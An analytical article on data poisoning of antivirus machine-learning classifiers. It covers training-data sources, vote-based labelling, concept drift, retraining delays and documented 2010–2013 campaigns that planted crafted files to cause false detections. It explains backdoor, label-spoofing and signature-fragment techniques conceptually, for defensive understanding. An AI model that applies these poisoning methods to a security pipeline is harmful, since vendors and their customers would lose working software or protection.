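# Data poisoning of malware classifiers and the pressure to retrain them quickly

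## How a malware classifier is trained and where outsiders can reach it

Antivirus software has to decide whether a file is harmful before the file does any damage, usually without human review. Older products relied on signatures, byte patterns that analysts had picked out of known malicious programs. Vendors have increasingly added malware classifiers, which are models that use a file's measured properties to predict whether it is malicious or benign. To train a classifier, engineers give a learning algorithm a large collection of files labeled malicious or benign, and the algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels.

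Whoever supplies the examples therefore has some influence over the rule. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that a model trained on it makes errors the attacker wants. Security vendors have more reason to worry about this than most users of machine learning, because many of their training files come from strangers, some of whom write malware. Vendors also have to keep retraining, because malware and ordinary software both change and old models lose accuracy (researchers call this concept drift). Each retraining takes in another batch of outside files.

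### Collection

VirusTotal is a scanning service that Google owns. According to its *How it works*, anyone can submit a file from a browser or with a script, and more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services inspect submissions. VirusTotal shares the results with the submitter and with its partner companies, "who use results to improve their own systems". Paying customers may also get the file itself, for example through a threat feed, which is a shared stream of submitted files and verdicts. VirusTotal (2021) advertised its feed as a live stream of reports on more than a million analyses a day, with a link for downloading each file.

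Customer machines are another source. The vendor's product sends back telemetry, a record of the files it has encountered and its verdict on each. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compares a year of the VirusTotal feed with the telemetry of a large security vendor with tens of millions of customer devices. In late 2021 the feed included about a million files a day that were new to VirusTotal. The telemetry covered 17 times as many files as the feed in the same month (686.5 million against 39.8 million), but most of them were harmless. The vendor's product raised alerts on 1.9 million malicious files, while the feed contained 14.8 million files that at least four engines flagged. Only 1.2% to 1.8% of the malicious files in the feed also appeared in the telemetry. The telemetry contained only descriptions of files, so a vendor that wants to train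 on a file must still obtain a copy.

Vendors also trade files and verdicts with each other. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), by Microsoft employees Batchelder and Jia, describes how their company's system worked at the time. It received samples, file reputations and verdicts from the rest of the industry, and telemetry and samples from customers. It could also request more samples on demand. The system produced signatures, so the paper is not evidence of how classifiers were trained, but it does show that our uploaded program could reach a vendor by several routes at once.

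Companies often train on strangers' files rather than only on files they have gathered and checked themselves. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons. Satisfactory detection takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and benign software is hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones, and software built with different compilers. Earlier research cited by van Liebergen and colleagues found that 94% of the files in antivirus telemetry each appeared on only one device. Similarly, Windows Defender slides from the Virus Bulletin conference (2017) report that 96% of malware was seen only once.

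A classifier trained on a narrow collection of files can learn false patterns. Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* uses file size as an example. If every file above 10 MB in the training set happens to be malicious, the model learns that large files are malicious and flags harmless ones on customers' machines. The remedy is to add more, and more varied, benign files, which are the hardest for a single company to collect.

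### Features

The classifier receives a list of features that software extracts from the uploaded program, rather than the program itself. Each feature is a measured property, such as the file's size, its number of sections or the permissions it requests.

Static analysis takes these measurements without running the file. It is fast and safe for the user because the product can act before the program starts, but encryption and obfuscation (deliberately scrambling code) can defeat it. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what it does. VirusTotal does this automatically with submitted samples. Behaviour is harder to disguise, but recording it takes time and computing power that a customer's laptop may not have to spare. Many commercial products therefore check static features first, and most poisoning research concerns static classifiers.

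A classifier cannot distinguish between two files with the same feature values. Changing a part of the program that no feature measures therefore does not affect the classifier's input, but it may completely change how another company's antivirus engine classifies the file.

### Labels by vote

Our program now needs a label. Human analysts are too few to examine a million new files a day, so dataset builders commonly count verdicts. Write *v*ᵢ = 1 if engine *i* flags the file and 0 if it does not. The file counts as malicious when

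*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ ≥ *t*,

where *n* is the number of engines and *t* a threshold that the dataset builder picks. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, gives the example of a file that 34 of 72 engines flag, and recommends *t* = 4.

Researchers have not agreed on a value for *t*, the number of engines that must flag a file for it to count as malicious. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal and found 50 that required only one engine to flag a file, 15 with fixed thresholds of five or more, and a few that required half of all engines. In the feed that van Liebergen and colleagues studied, 47% of new files counted as malicious when first seen with *t* = 1 and 41% with *t* = 4. At a million new files a day, roughly 60,000 files daily would be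 labeled malicious at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

The engines' votes also change over time. On hand-labelled Android apps, *Maat* (2020) found that thresholds of three or four engines gave more accurate labels than thresholds of one engine or half the engines, and that the accuracy of a fixed threshold changed within four months. VirusTotal did not rescan stored apps unless a user asked. Yet 104 of the 115 papers surveyed by Zhu and colleagues used a single snapshot of the verdicts.

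Voting makes one vendor's training labels depend on other vendors' verdicts. If enough engines misclassify our program, every training set that uses the voting rule will mislabel it. Voting protects against this only to the extent that the engines err independently. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts correlate strongly, which is unsurprising given that the engines' makers see each other's results. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) calls this a transitive trust dependency, in which the classifier's makers trust labels that rest on signatures someone else wrote.

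There is no public information on how far commercial classifiers depend on such votes. Several widely used research datasets do depend on them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that EMBER, a standard collection of features from Windows programs, takes its labels from VirusTotal results. Severi and colleagues, two of whom worked at the security company FireEye, describe a typical vendor pipeline that buys labelled files from outside platforms and adds a small set of proprietary, vetted ones. Lan and colleagues, however, do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions.

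Kaspersky describes a different method, in which its systems group incoming files by similarity. An unknown file can take the label of known files in its group, and analysts handle the groups that remain unclear. The company also uses a large model in its laboratory to label unknown files, then trains the small model it ships to customers on those labelled files. This reduces its dependence on other companies, but an error in the laboratory model carries over directly to the product.

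### Training, validation and release

Once they have features and labels, engineers choose a type of model, often an ensemble of decision trees or a neural network. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the training labels as closely as possible. To validate the trained model, the engineers run it on files it did not train on and count the false positives (harmless files flagged as malicious) and false negatives (malicious files classified as harmless).

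Most classifiers output a score, and the vendor sets the threshold above which the product raises an alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. Vendors strongly prefer a high threshold. Kaspersky aims for a false positive rate as close to zero as possible and warns that even one error in a million benign files can have serious consequences, for instance if the product removes a driver that the operating system needs.

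Vendors scan so many files that even a very low false positive rate affects many harmless ones. One vendor's telemetry covered 686.5 million files in a month, nearly all of them harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign file in 10,000 would flag nearly 69,000 of them. At one in a million the number would still be close to 700, and any of these could be a program that thousands of people use. Another layer of defence may still catch a malicious file that the classifier misses, but a false positive breaks working software on many machines at once, and customers know whom to blame. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports a case in which three wrong detections affected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft's customers, although the company corrected them within eight hours. ITPro's *Microsoft Defender causes 'mass confusion' after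 legitimate apps trigger ransomware alerts* reports that when another Microsoft update raised alarms over legitimate applications, the fix took around 12 hours.

So vendors test a model before release and monitor it afterwards. Batchelder and Jia list a validation pipeline, large collections of known clean files and live monitoring as Microsoft's protections against false positives. These are good at finding errors on familiar software but give much less protection against a model that errs only on files the testers do not have.

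After release, the product classifies new files and sends its verdicts to the vendor as telemetry. Customers also report errors. Microsoft's users can submit false positives and false negatives through a web portal, and text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) explains that the company's threat researchers evaluate these reports before creating or removing detections. Other vendors typically offer something similar. Corrected verdicts are obvious candidates for the next training set, but vendors publish little about how much weight they give customer reports in training.

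### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker who only wants to get one malicious file past a trained model can alter the file until the model misses it. This is called evasion, and it leaves the training data unchanged. In poisoning, the attacker changes what the model learns and benefits after the next retraining. Poisoning takes more initial work and more patience, but Severi and colleagues argue that a successful attack can give the attacker a general way to get many malicious files past the classifier.

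Evasion can turn into poisoning without anyone planning it. If an altered file fools the engines that supply the labels, it may enter a later training set as benign. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) models this with τ, the fraction of evasive files in the training data that carry the wrong label. When τ = 0, all of them are labelled malicious, and training on them is a standard defence in which the model learns from the attacker's tricks. The files do the most harm at τ = 1, when all of them are labelled benign.

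Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants. Lan and colleagues express the goal as two nested optimisation problems. The vendor picks the model *f*\* that minimises training error on *D* ∪ *P*, where *D* is the honest data and *P* the planted data. The attacker, knowing that the vendor will do this, picks *P* to maximise the error of *f*\* on some set of files *T*. The choice of *T* separates the aims:

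- For general degradation, *T* is everything the model will meet. An attacker might fill a feed with mislabelled harmless programs until the retrained classifier raises so many false alarms that customers switch it off.
- For an error on one chosen file, *T* holds that file alone. A dishonest company could plant near-copies of a rival's installer under malicious labels, so that the next model blocks the installer.
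- For a backdoor, *T* holds every malicious file that carries a chosen pattern of feature values, the trigger. Criminals could spread harmless utilities with an odd combination of values, wait for the retraining, and then release ransomware with the same combination.

For a backdoor attack, Severi and colleagues write *F* for the model the vendor would have trained on clean data and *F*_b for the poisoned one. Ideally for the attacker, *F*_b returns "benign" for any malicious file with the trigger and also satisfies *F*_b(*x*) = *F*(*x*) for every ordinary file *x*. A model that met these conditions exactly would pass every test made of ordinary files. An attack on one chosen file is nearly as hard to detect. General degradation is easier to detect, and competent validation has a fair chance of catching it before release.

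Attacks also differ in how the attacker deals with labels. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct. A harmless utility with an unusual number of sections is labeled "benign", but training on it teaches the model to treat that number as a sign of a benign file. In label flipping, the attacker changes the label but not the file, for example by breaking into the vendor's database and changing a known Trojan's entry from "malicious" to "benign". In label spoofing, the attacker gets a file mislabeled without editing the database. The attacker adds an inert fragment of known malware to a harmless app, and engines that search for the fragment flag the app. If enough engines flag it, their vote labels it "malicious". Yang and colleagues also study the reverse, in which small changes to malware lead engines to pass it as benign.

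### What an outsider can and cannot do

Label flipping requires an insider or a break-in, and research on outside attackers mostly excludes it. An outsider's powers are modest and easy to obtain. He can submit unlimited files under different accounts, publish software that customers' machines will report, and file false positive complaints. He can also send false telemetry, which Batchelder and Jia listed as a way to corrupt a file's reputation. He gets feedback too, because a scanning service shows every submitter the engines' verdicts. Malware developers already use VirusTotal to revise their programs until no engine detects them, and a poisoner can use it to check whether the engines have adopted a spoofed label.

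An outside attacker usually cannot edit the vendor's database, assign a label directly or see the model. Nor can he make a vendor select his file from the feed. Severi and colleagues also doubt that he can tamper with the training procedure, since security companies tend to train in-house or at least keep control of the software. They therefore studied clean-label attacks, and *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) starts from the same premise. Label spoofing shows that this premise slightly overstates how well vendors are protected, because an attacker who cannot assign labels may still be able to cause them to be assigned.

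Researchers disagree more about what the attacker knows. Severi and colleagues test several attackers, one who knows the features, the model and the training data, and others who lack some of that knowledge or can change only a few features. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier and sees only the engines' verdicts. That assumption fits a stranger attacking a commercial product much better, and results that assume full knowledge are best read as a worst case.

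The number of files an attacker needs to plant also limits him, though how much depends on his aim. One per cent of a training set of 100 million files is a million files, about as many new files as VirusTotal received worldwide in a day in late 2021. Planting that many would take a conspicuous operation, but a few hundred would go unnoticed among the other submissions. Severi and colleagues note that screening submissions is onerous for vendors because there are so many and because the work requires specialists and dedicated tools.

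## Why vendors must keep retraining, and what delay costs

Checking submitted files takes time, and until a vendor finishes, its customers rely on a model trained on older files. The harm from this delay depends on how fast the old model loses accuracy and how long the vendor must wait for trustworthy labels on the new files. Researchers have studied both, mostly using public collections of timestamped files.

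### How a fixed classifier loses accuracy

Training sets a boundary between malicious and benign feature values, and that boundary stays fixed while software changes. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a ransomware detector with two features, the number of times a program writes data and the complexity of its internal calls. If these values shift in both newer ransomware and newer harmless programs, some of the programs fall on the wrong side of the old boundary.

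Most studies of the problem report an F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, recall is the share of malicious files it catches, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that raises no false alarms but misses half the malware has an F1 of 0.67.

Early published scores hid the decline because researchers tested their classifiers on files from the same years as the training data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two well-known classifiers using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. With the years mixed at random, the classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the two later years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Random mixing tends to put at least one member of every malware family (a group of related malicious programs) into the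 training set, whereas a deployed classifier also has to classify families that did not exist when it was trained. The gap shows how much random mixing inflates the scores, but it is not a rate of decline.

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) used BODMAS, a collection of Windows files with the date each first appeared. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on static features of files from September 2019 or earlier, then tested it on each of the next twelve months without retraining. F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91.

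Most of the decline came late in the period. For families in its training data, the model missed fewer than 5% of files in each of the first nine months, then 11% in July 2020, 14% in August and 15% in September. It did worse on unfamiliar families, missing half of their files in the first month and 27% in the last, and the share of malware from these families grew from about 3% to 15%. These figures imply that the overall miss rate rose from about 5% to 17%. About three quarters of the September misses came from families the model had trained on, so a vendor that retrained only when a new family made the news would have been responding to the smaller source of misses.

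Chen and colleagues saw a sharper drop on EMBER. Their classifier, trained on early 2017 files and never updated, lost 17% of its F1 score after January 2018 and did not recover. Some of that loss occurred because EMBER's creators deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 files.

Features drawn from a program's behaviour can slow the decline, because behaviour is harder to disguise than static properties. Saul and colleagues gave sandbox reports on the first month's malware to a large language model, which wrote rules for detecting suspicious behaviour. They threw out any rule that flagged a harmless file from that month. A majority vote among the rules, the decision trees and the language model's own verdicts still scored 0.975 after a year with no retraining.

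This is good evidence that constant retraining is not the only answer to concept drift. However, the method needs a sandbox report on every file, and a sandbox run can take five minutes or more. Malware that detects the sandbox, or crashes in it, also leaves little for the rules to match. The language model's training data may also have included the BODMAS files, so Saul and colleagues repeated the rule-writing with malware first seen in 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The new rules caught 93.9% of 589 test files, against 94.2% for the original rules on BODMAS. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but because all the new malware came from one year, the test gives little evidence of how well the rules work over time.

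### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

A simple policy is to retrain at fixed intervals. Chen and colleagues tried this on Android apps from 2015 to 2021, retraining a neural network every month on the previous three months of apps and testing it on the next month's apps. Its performance stayed high, while the performance of a copy trained only once declined.

They also compared two versions of the retrained model. One kept the 20,000 features selected from the first three months, and the other selected a new set at each retraining. The two performed almost identically, although the number of distinct features in the data had grown from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. So the old model mainly lacked fresh labelled files, not new features, and outsiders can influence those files.

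The experiment assumed plentiful labels, so its results are an upper bound on what retraining can do. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, reports that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

A vendor can instead retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm that new files no longer resemble old ones. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared this approach with fixed schedules. They took 23,190 samples from five Android malware families, sorted each family by date and split it into batches of 50, with 30 files for training and 20 for testing. The classifier had to tell a changing family from a second, fixed one. The researchers trained a static model on the first batch only, retrained a periodic model on every batch, and retrained a drift-triggered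 model after an alarm.

The researchers tried three detectors, none of which needs labels:

- A one-class support vector machine learns the region where most files in a batch fall. It then computes *r*, the number of files outside the region divided by the number inside, for the next batch. If *r* changes by more than a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm.
- A clustering detector groups the files from two neighbouring batches, measures how cleanly the groups separate, and raises an alarm if this measure jumps between one pair of batches and the next.
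- Maximum mean discrepancy is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution.

The results below are for a small neural network, averaged over all 20 pairings of families, with each detector at a mid-range setting.

| Retraining policy | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |
| One-class support vector machine | 94.9% | About 65% |
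| Clustering | 94.8% | About 58% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | About 69% |

On these numbers, a vendor could skip about two thirds of its retrainings and lose about two percentage points of accuracy. Retraining less often would also give planted data fewer chances to enter the training set, provided the attacker cannot set off the alarm.

I would not carry the numbers over to a commercial product, however.

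Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested models on telling two malware families apart, not on telling malware from harmless files. The static model had only 60 training files, which makes any retraining look good by comparison. The researchers also tuned the models on the test files, which they describe as giving an upper bound on performance. Correct labels were available as soon as each batch arrived. A vendor can use a detector that works without labels to find out that files have changed, but still needs labels to retrain.

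### Choosing which files to label

Active learning reduces the labelling work. Analysts label a small selection of new files, ideally the most informative ones, and the vendor adds these to the training set. The selection often consists of the files on which the model is least confident, since labelling those is most likely to correct it.

Labelling a few files each month improved detection on BODMAS. Saul and colleagues retrained their decision trees monthly with a random 1% of the previous month's files, or about 70 files. Average recall over the year rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, and the false positive rate fell slightly. They report that BODMAS's creators had found random selection did about as well as more elaborate methods.

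Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, cite antivirus companies' estimate that human analysts can handle around 80 queries a day. If that means 80 per analyst, one person could label the monthly BODMAS sample in a day. At that rate, labelling one per cent of VirusTotal's million new files a day, or 10,000 files, would take 125 analysts. A vendor at that scale must either label a much smaller share or automate most of the labelling.

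### Why labels arrive late

Label delay is the time between a file's first appearance and when it receives a reliable label. Sandboxes are faster than analysts, but they have queues too. At five minutes a run, a million files a day would keep about 3,500 sandboxes busy around the clock.

Other companies' verdicts can change, so borrowing them may save less time than it seems. Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows files that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018 and had 65 engines rescan them daily for more than a year. Only 9.37% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine from day 50 to the end of the study. With only the five steadiest engines, 88% of files were stable from the first day and 95% by day 77. A steady engine is not necessarily accurate, since it may simply never correct its mistakes.

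More than half of the verdict changes were reversed the next day. Engine updates caused most changes, but in 15% of cases an engine with the same version and update date gave a different verdict on the same file, which Zhu and colleagues could not explain. Verdicts on Android apps are similarly unstable. *Maat* reports that over two weeks in April 2019, almost 85% of the apps in one collection had at least one changed verdict, and 23% had at least three.

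Labels decided by a vote are more stable than these figures suggest. If the threshold is four engines, a file flagged by 40 is still labelled malicious when one engine changes its verdict, but a file flagged by exactly four becomes benign. New malware that few engines detect is probably the most likely to be near the threshold, and it is also what the vendor most wants to learn from.

Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait for detections to settle. In the papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, researchers who waited did so for ten days to more than two years. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their collection in 2016 partly because earlier work had found that detections settle after about a year. A year's wait is acceptable for a research dataset, but a vendor that waited that long would train on malware its customers mostly no longer encountered.

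### Counting the cost in file-days

Accuracy on a given day does not show how long customers went unprotected. Botacin and Gomes propose a measure called exposure, which counts every malicious file again on each day it remains undetected:

Exposure = Σ (*d* = 1 to *D*) Σ (*s* = 1 to *S*) FN(*s*, *d*),

where *D* is the number of days, *S* the number of malicious files, and FN(*s*, *d*) is 1 if file *s* is in circulation but undetected on day *d*, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 malicious files get past a classifier. If the vendor starts detecting them after two days, the exposure is 200 × 2 = 400 file-days. If it takes five days, the exposure is 1,000. Any time the vendor spends holding new files back for checks adds to the same sum.

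The measure counts a file that reaches one computer the same as a file that reaches a million, and it keeps counting files that attackers have abandoned. The second point matters because, by Microsoft's count, nearly all malware is seen only once, and detecting a file that nobody will meet again protects nobody. But delay can still do harm if the attacker keeps releasing similar files. Suppose he releases 200 new variants a day, each in use for one day, and the retrained model would catch them all. A two-day delay again adds 400 file-days, and a five-day delay adds 1,000.

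Botacin and Gomes used exposure to compare four arrangements:

1. A classifier that never changes.
2. A classifier that retrains when a drift detector finds too many errors, with correct labels available immediately.
3. The same classifier with labels from a sandbox, which can process only a limited number of files at a time.
4. The sandbox arrangement plus another classifier that supplies pseudo-labels, provisional labels that the vendor uses until the sandbox delivers its own.

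The simulation used DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, sorted by date and divided into 250 periods of 500 files. The classifier was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, and only settings with a false positive rate below 1% were kept. Retraining was instantaneous, which isolated the effect of late labels.

Retraining when drift was detected roughly halved exposure compared with never retraining, but late labels reduced this gain. With one drift detector, a label delay of 81 periods raised exposure by half, and longer delays left the vendor no better off than if it had never retrained. With a detector that reacts earlier, the threshold was 61 periods. These detectors compare predictions with true labels, so late labels delay both drift detection and the training data.

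Botacin and Gomes then varied how many of the 500 files the sandbox could process in each period. The table shows exposure when every file is queued, as a percentage of exposure in the ideal case, where the sandbox keeps up with all the files.

| Sandbox capacity per period | Sandbox labels only | With pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 files | 172% | 143% |
| 50 files | 139% | 137% |
| 200 files | 114% | 122% |
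| 300 files | 104% | 124% |
| 500 files | 100% | 111% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 75% more opportunity for attackers under realistic delays comes from an extreme case, with the smallest queue and a sandbox that receives only files on which the classifier has low confidence. With a sandbox that can process 40% of files, the increase is 14%.

According to the paper's abstract, pseudo-labels reduce the loss to 30% of its original value, but its list of findings gives an average reduction in exposure of about 30%. The results support neither claim. With the smallest queue, exposure falls from 172% to 143% of the ideal case. This drop of 29 percentage points may be the source of the 30% figure, but it is a 17% reduction in total exposure and a 40% reduction in the excess over the ideal. With larger queues, pseudo-labels often increased exposure. Across the paper's 25 combinations of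 queue size and confidence threshold, they lowered exposure in eight, made no difference in two and raised it in 15.

Pseudo-labels are useful mainly to a vendor whose sandbox is badly overloaded. The classifier that produces them also has to be kept up to date, or they soon do more harm than good. An attacker who can predict that classifier's mistakes may be able to get mislabeled samples into the training set.

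In the same experiments, sending only uncertain files to the sandbox had mixed results. With full capacity, sending files below 90% confidence meant processing an average of 261 of the 500 files and raised exposure by only 5%. Sending those below 80% confidence cut the number to 48 and raised exposure by 25%. But when the sandbox could process only 50 files, queueing everything gave lower exposure (139%) than sending only files below 80% confidence (150%).

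It is uncertain how far these results apply to real vendors. A period in the simulation could stand for a day or a few hours, and Botacin and Gomes report finding no reliable field data on the delays companies accept. A false positive rate of 1% is also far too high for a commercial product. Stricter confidence thresholds for raising an alarm left exposure close to the level with no detection, so a vendor that insists on very few false positives would probably start from a worse position. The general pattern does not seem specific to DREBIN, since repeating the experiment on about 284,000 apps from 2016 and 2017 gave similar curves.

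### How much pressure vendors face

Saul and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2025 statement that it blocked 4.5 million new malware files a day. This is the company's own count, and it counts files rather than new kinds of malware. An attacker who automatically repackages one program a thousand times adds a thousand files to the count, but a classifier may need to learn very little to catch them all.

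Vendors can distribute updates quickly. Zhu and colleagues observed that VirusTotal updates its engines daily, though an engine update may contain new signatures rather than a retrained classifier. Recognising a new threat can take much longer. Botacin and Gomes cite an earlier study in which half of antivirus products took around 19 days to respond, and other work suggesting that companies accept a week's delay. For the 200 files in the example, those delays would mean 3,800 and 1,400 file-days. If such delays are still typical, an extra day of checking would be a modest addition, but it would be a large one for a vendor that normally reacts within hours.

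AI-written malware could increase the pressure to retrain by making new variants easier to produce. Saul and colleagues predict that AI tools will increase the scale and sophistication of malware campaigns, but their test on 2026 malware did not separate AI-written files from others, so it cannot confirm this prediction. A rise in the number of new files would not show that AI was responsible, because attackers were automating repackaging long before they had language models. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier retrained monthly lost accuracy faster between retrainings on 2026 files than the same kind of classifier did on 2020 files.

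## Recorded attempts to mislead vendors' automated systems

An antivirus vendor in a hurry can label a new file by copying another company's verdict, and most recorded attempts to mislead vendors exploited this. The earliest were demonstrations with harmless files. By 2013, someone was using the same weakness to make antivirus products quarantine printer software on customers' computers.

### Demonstrations with harmless files

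In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Magnus Kalkuhl, a Kaspersky analyst, described the experiment in *On the way to better testing*, a post on Securelist, the company's research site.

Kaspersky repeated the experiment, using more files, for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010. Its staff created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them, and re-uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten falsely detected files, with as many as 14 companies flagging the same file.

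Later accounts confuse the two experiments. In 2015 Reuters reported that Kaspersky had made ten harmless files and told VirusTotal it regarded them as malicious. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, summarised the Reuters story but attributed the ten files to the German magazine. Kalkuhl's post shows that the magazine made one file and Kaspersky made 20. He was writing within weeks of the press tour and had no obvious reason to misstate who made them. Kaspersky Lab (2015) also gave the figure as 20 in its answer to Reuters, and stressed that the files were useless as well as harmless, so a false detection could not disrupt anyone's work.

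The figure of 14 companies overstates how much copying there was. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), a reply from researchers at the rival company ESET, pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one company had called them "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. Some engines may also have flagged files independently, using heuristics (rules of thumb for judging unfamiliar files). Kalkuhl accepted that aggressive heuristics probably explained some of the detections. His post gives no results for the ten files without a fake detection, which could have shown how many detections came from heuristics because engines had no Kaspersky verdict to copy for those files.

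As the ESET researchers understood an article by the journalist Larry Seltzer, at least two products had flagged a "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. The researchers asked whether some vendor had responded to the fake detections with a heuristic that picked up on the compiler. If so, the false label had spread from the planted files to an unrelated program. A classifier trained on false labels can make the same mistake.

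Kalkuhl blamed the copying on product tests. Magazines ordered cheap tests with hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, so testers counted how many scanners flagged each file. A company that correctly ignored a harmless file therefore looked worse than competitors that had flagged it. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley agreed that false positives could spread from vendor to vendor and distort such tests. *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010), by the testing organisation AV-Comparatives, notes that some of the industry's shared data seemed "to be poisoned" with clean files reported as common malware. The testers removed the files but did not establish whether anyone had put them there on purpose.

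Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, ran a similar test but did not flag the files as malicious itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told Krebs in 2015 that more than three years earlier the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained what they were. The laboratory replied that seven antivirus products flagged them. A week later, half of the products flagged them. The first seven detections must have been ordinary mistakes, perhaps provoked by the modifications, and the later ones look like copying. This is weaker evidence than Kaspersky's experiment. Kaspersky gave its files to journalists so that they could repeat the test, whereas Sharov was recalling an old trial of about two files and had a commercial interest in showing that his rivals copied.

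### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

Kaspersky was itself a victim in November 2012, according to Eugene Kaspersky's *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015). The company's products flagged three legitimate programs: the Steam games client, the Mail.ru game centre and the Chinese messaging program QQ. For several months beforehand, its laboratory had received slightly modified copies of these programs through VirusTotal and other exchange channels. Someone had added pieces of malicious code to them, apparently in the places where automated systems would look. The laboratory judged the copies malicious and stored them in its database, several dozen files in all.

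The false positives began only when the programs' real developers released new versions, which Kaspersky's system flagged because it found very similar files in its database. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to a poisoned malware classifier, because the planted examples caused errors on files that did not exist when the attacker planted them. However, Eugene Kaspersky described a comparison with stored files, not a trained model, and he wrote his account to rebut an accusation. His company declined to give Reuters copies of the planted files.

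Microsoft's engineers gave a more detailed account, before anyone had accused a particular company. The first wave of files reached Microsoft between 6 March and 12 April 2013. Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 crafted clean files, none of which they had ever seen on a real computer. The sender had inserted fragments of antivirus signatures into harmless programs' resource sections, which hold items such as icons and text. The sender then submitted the files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

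The fragments made harmless files look infected to several vendors' engines. Many vendors passed the files on and wrote signatures for them. Microsoft's automated system misclassified the files as obfuscated malware and generated what the company called a proactive signature, which matches related files as well as the original sample. But the system had based the signature on the harmless part of the file, so it also matched genuine software. A partner company that had copied a signature also had a false positive.

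Crafted files caused the three wrong detections of 7 March, which reached hundreds of thousands of Microsoft's customers. Jia and Batchelder report that the wrongly detected programs were an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson program and a small file utility, and that the crafted files had arrived the day before. Customers telephoned to complain, and Batchelder told Reuters that it took him about six hours to work out why the product had quarantined the printer software. The automated pipeline had received the crafted files and released the faulty detections within about a day, which left no time for anyone to examine the files.

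A second wave began on 29 April and was still under way when Batchelder and Jia spoke in October. It consisted of about 2,000 junk files, neither useful programs nor working malware. Each of Microsoft's static signatures was meant to identify one particular file by a short checksum, a number computed from the file's contents. Different files can have the same checksum, and the sender seemed to be looking for such collisions. One junk file matched the signature of a known Trojan. Another collided with a harmless game emulator and nearly caused a false positive. The junk files also contained fragments of signatures, which led vendors that others trusted to flag them.

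Batchelder and Jia thought the first wave was meant to find weaknesses in the automation and the second to find weaknesses in the signatures, though they labeled both goals as assumed. They expected attackers to target a specific victim next by altering real malware so that the resulting signature also matched the victim's program.

The total number of crafted files is unclear. According to *Weaponized Antivirus* (2013), a press report on a talk by Batchelder, Microsoft was receiving about 10,000 "poisoned" files a month from other companies, and such files made up about 0.1 per cent of its customers' telemetry. The two waves on the slides total only about 2,300 files in seven months. Batchelder may have been counting repeated copies, or a broader class of suspicious files. The slides are the safer source for the size of the two waves.

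Two crafted files entered the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Andreas Marx of AV-Test traced their route. Vendors gave files to aggregators, which shared them with testers and other vendors. The testers curated their samples but trusted the vendors who had supplied them. A product that correctly ignored the two files therefore risked losing marks. Kalkuhl had complained about this incentive to copy three years earlier.

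Microsoft changed its system in several ways:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| The system built signatures from the clean parts of crafted files | Detect crafted clean files automatically, and sign them only with static signatures |
| Static signatures relied on a checksum that different files could share | Require a match on SHA-1, a much longer fingerprint of the file |
| Someone might be sending false telemetry | Monitor telemetry for anomalies |
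| Repeated sharing and detection made crafted files look more important than they were | Require companies that share samples to attest where they came from; stop giving files "credit" for detections; raise awareness of the problem; set up a working group across vendors |

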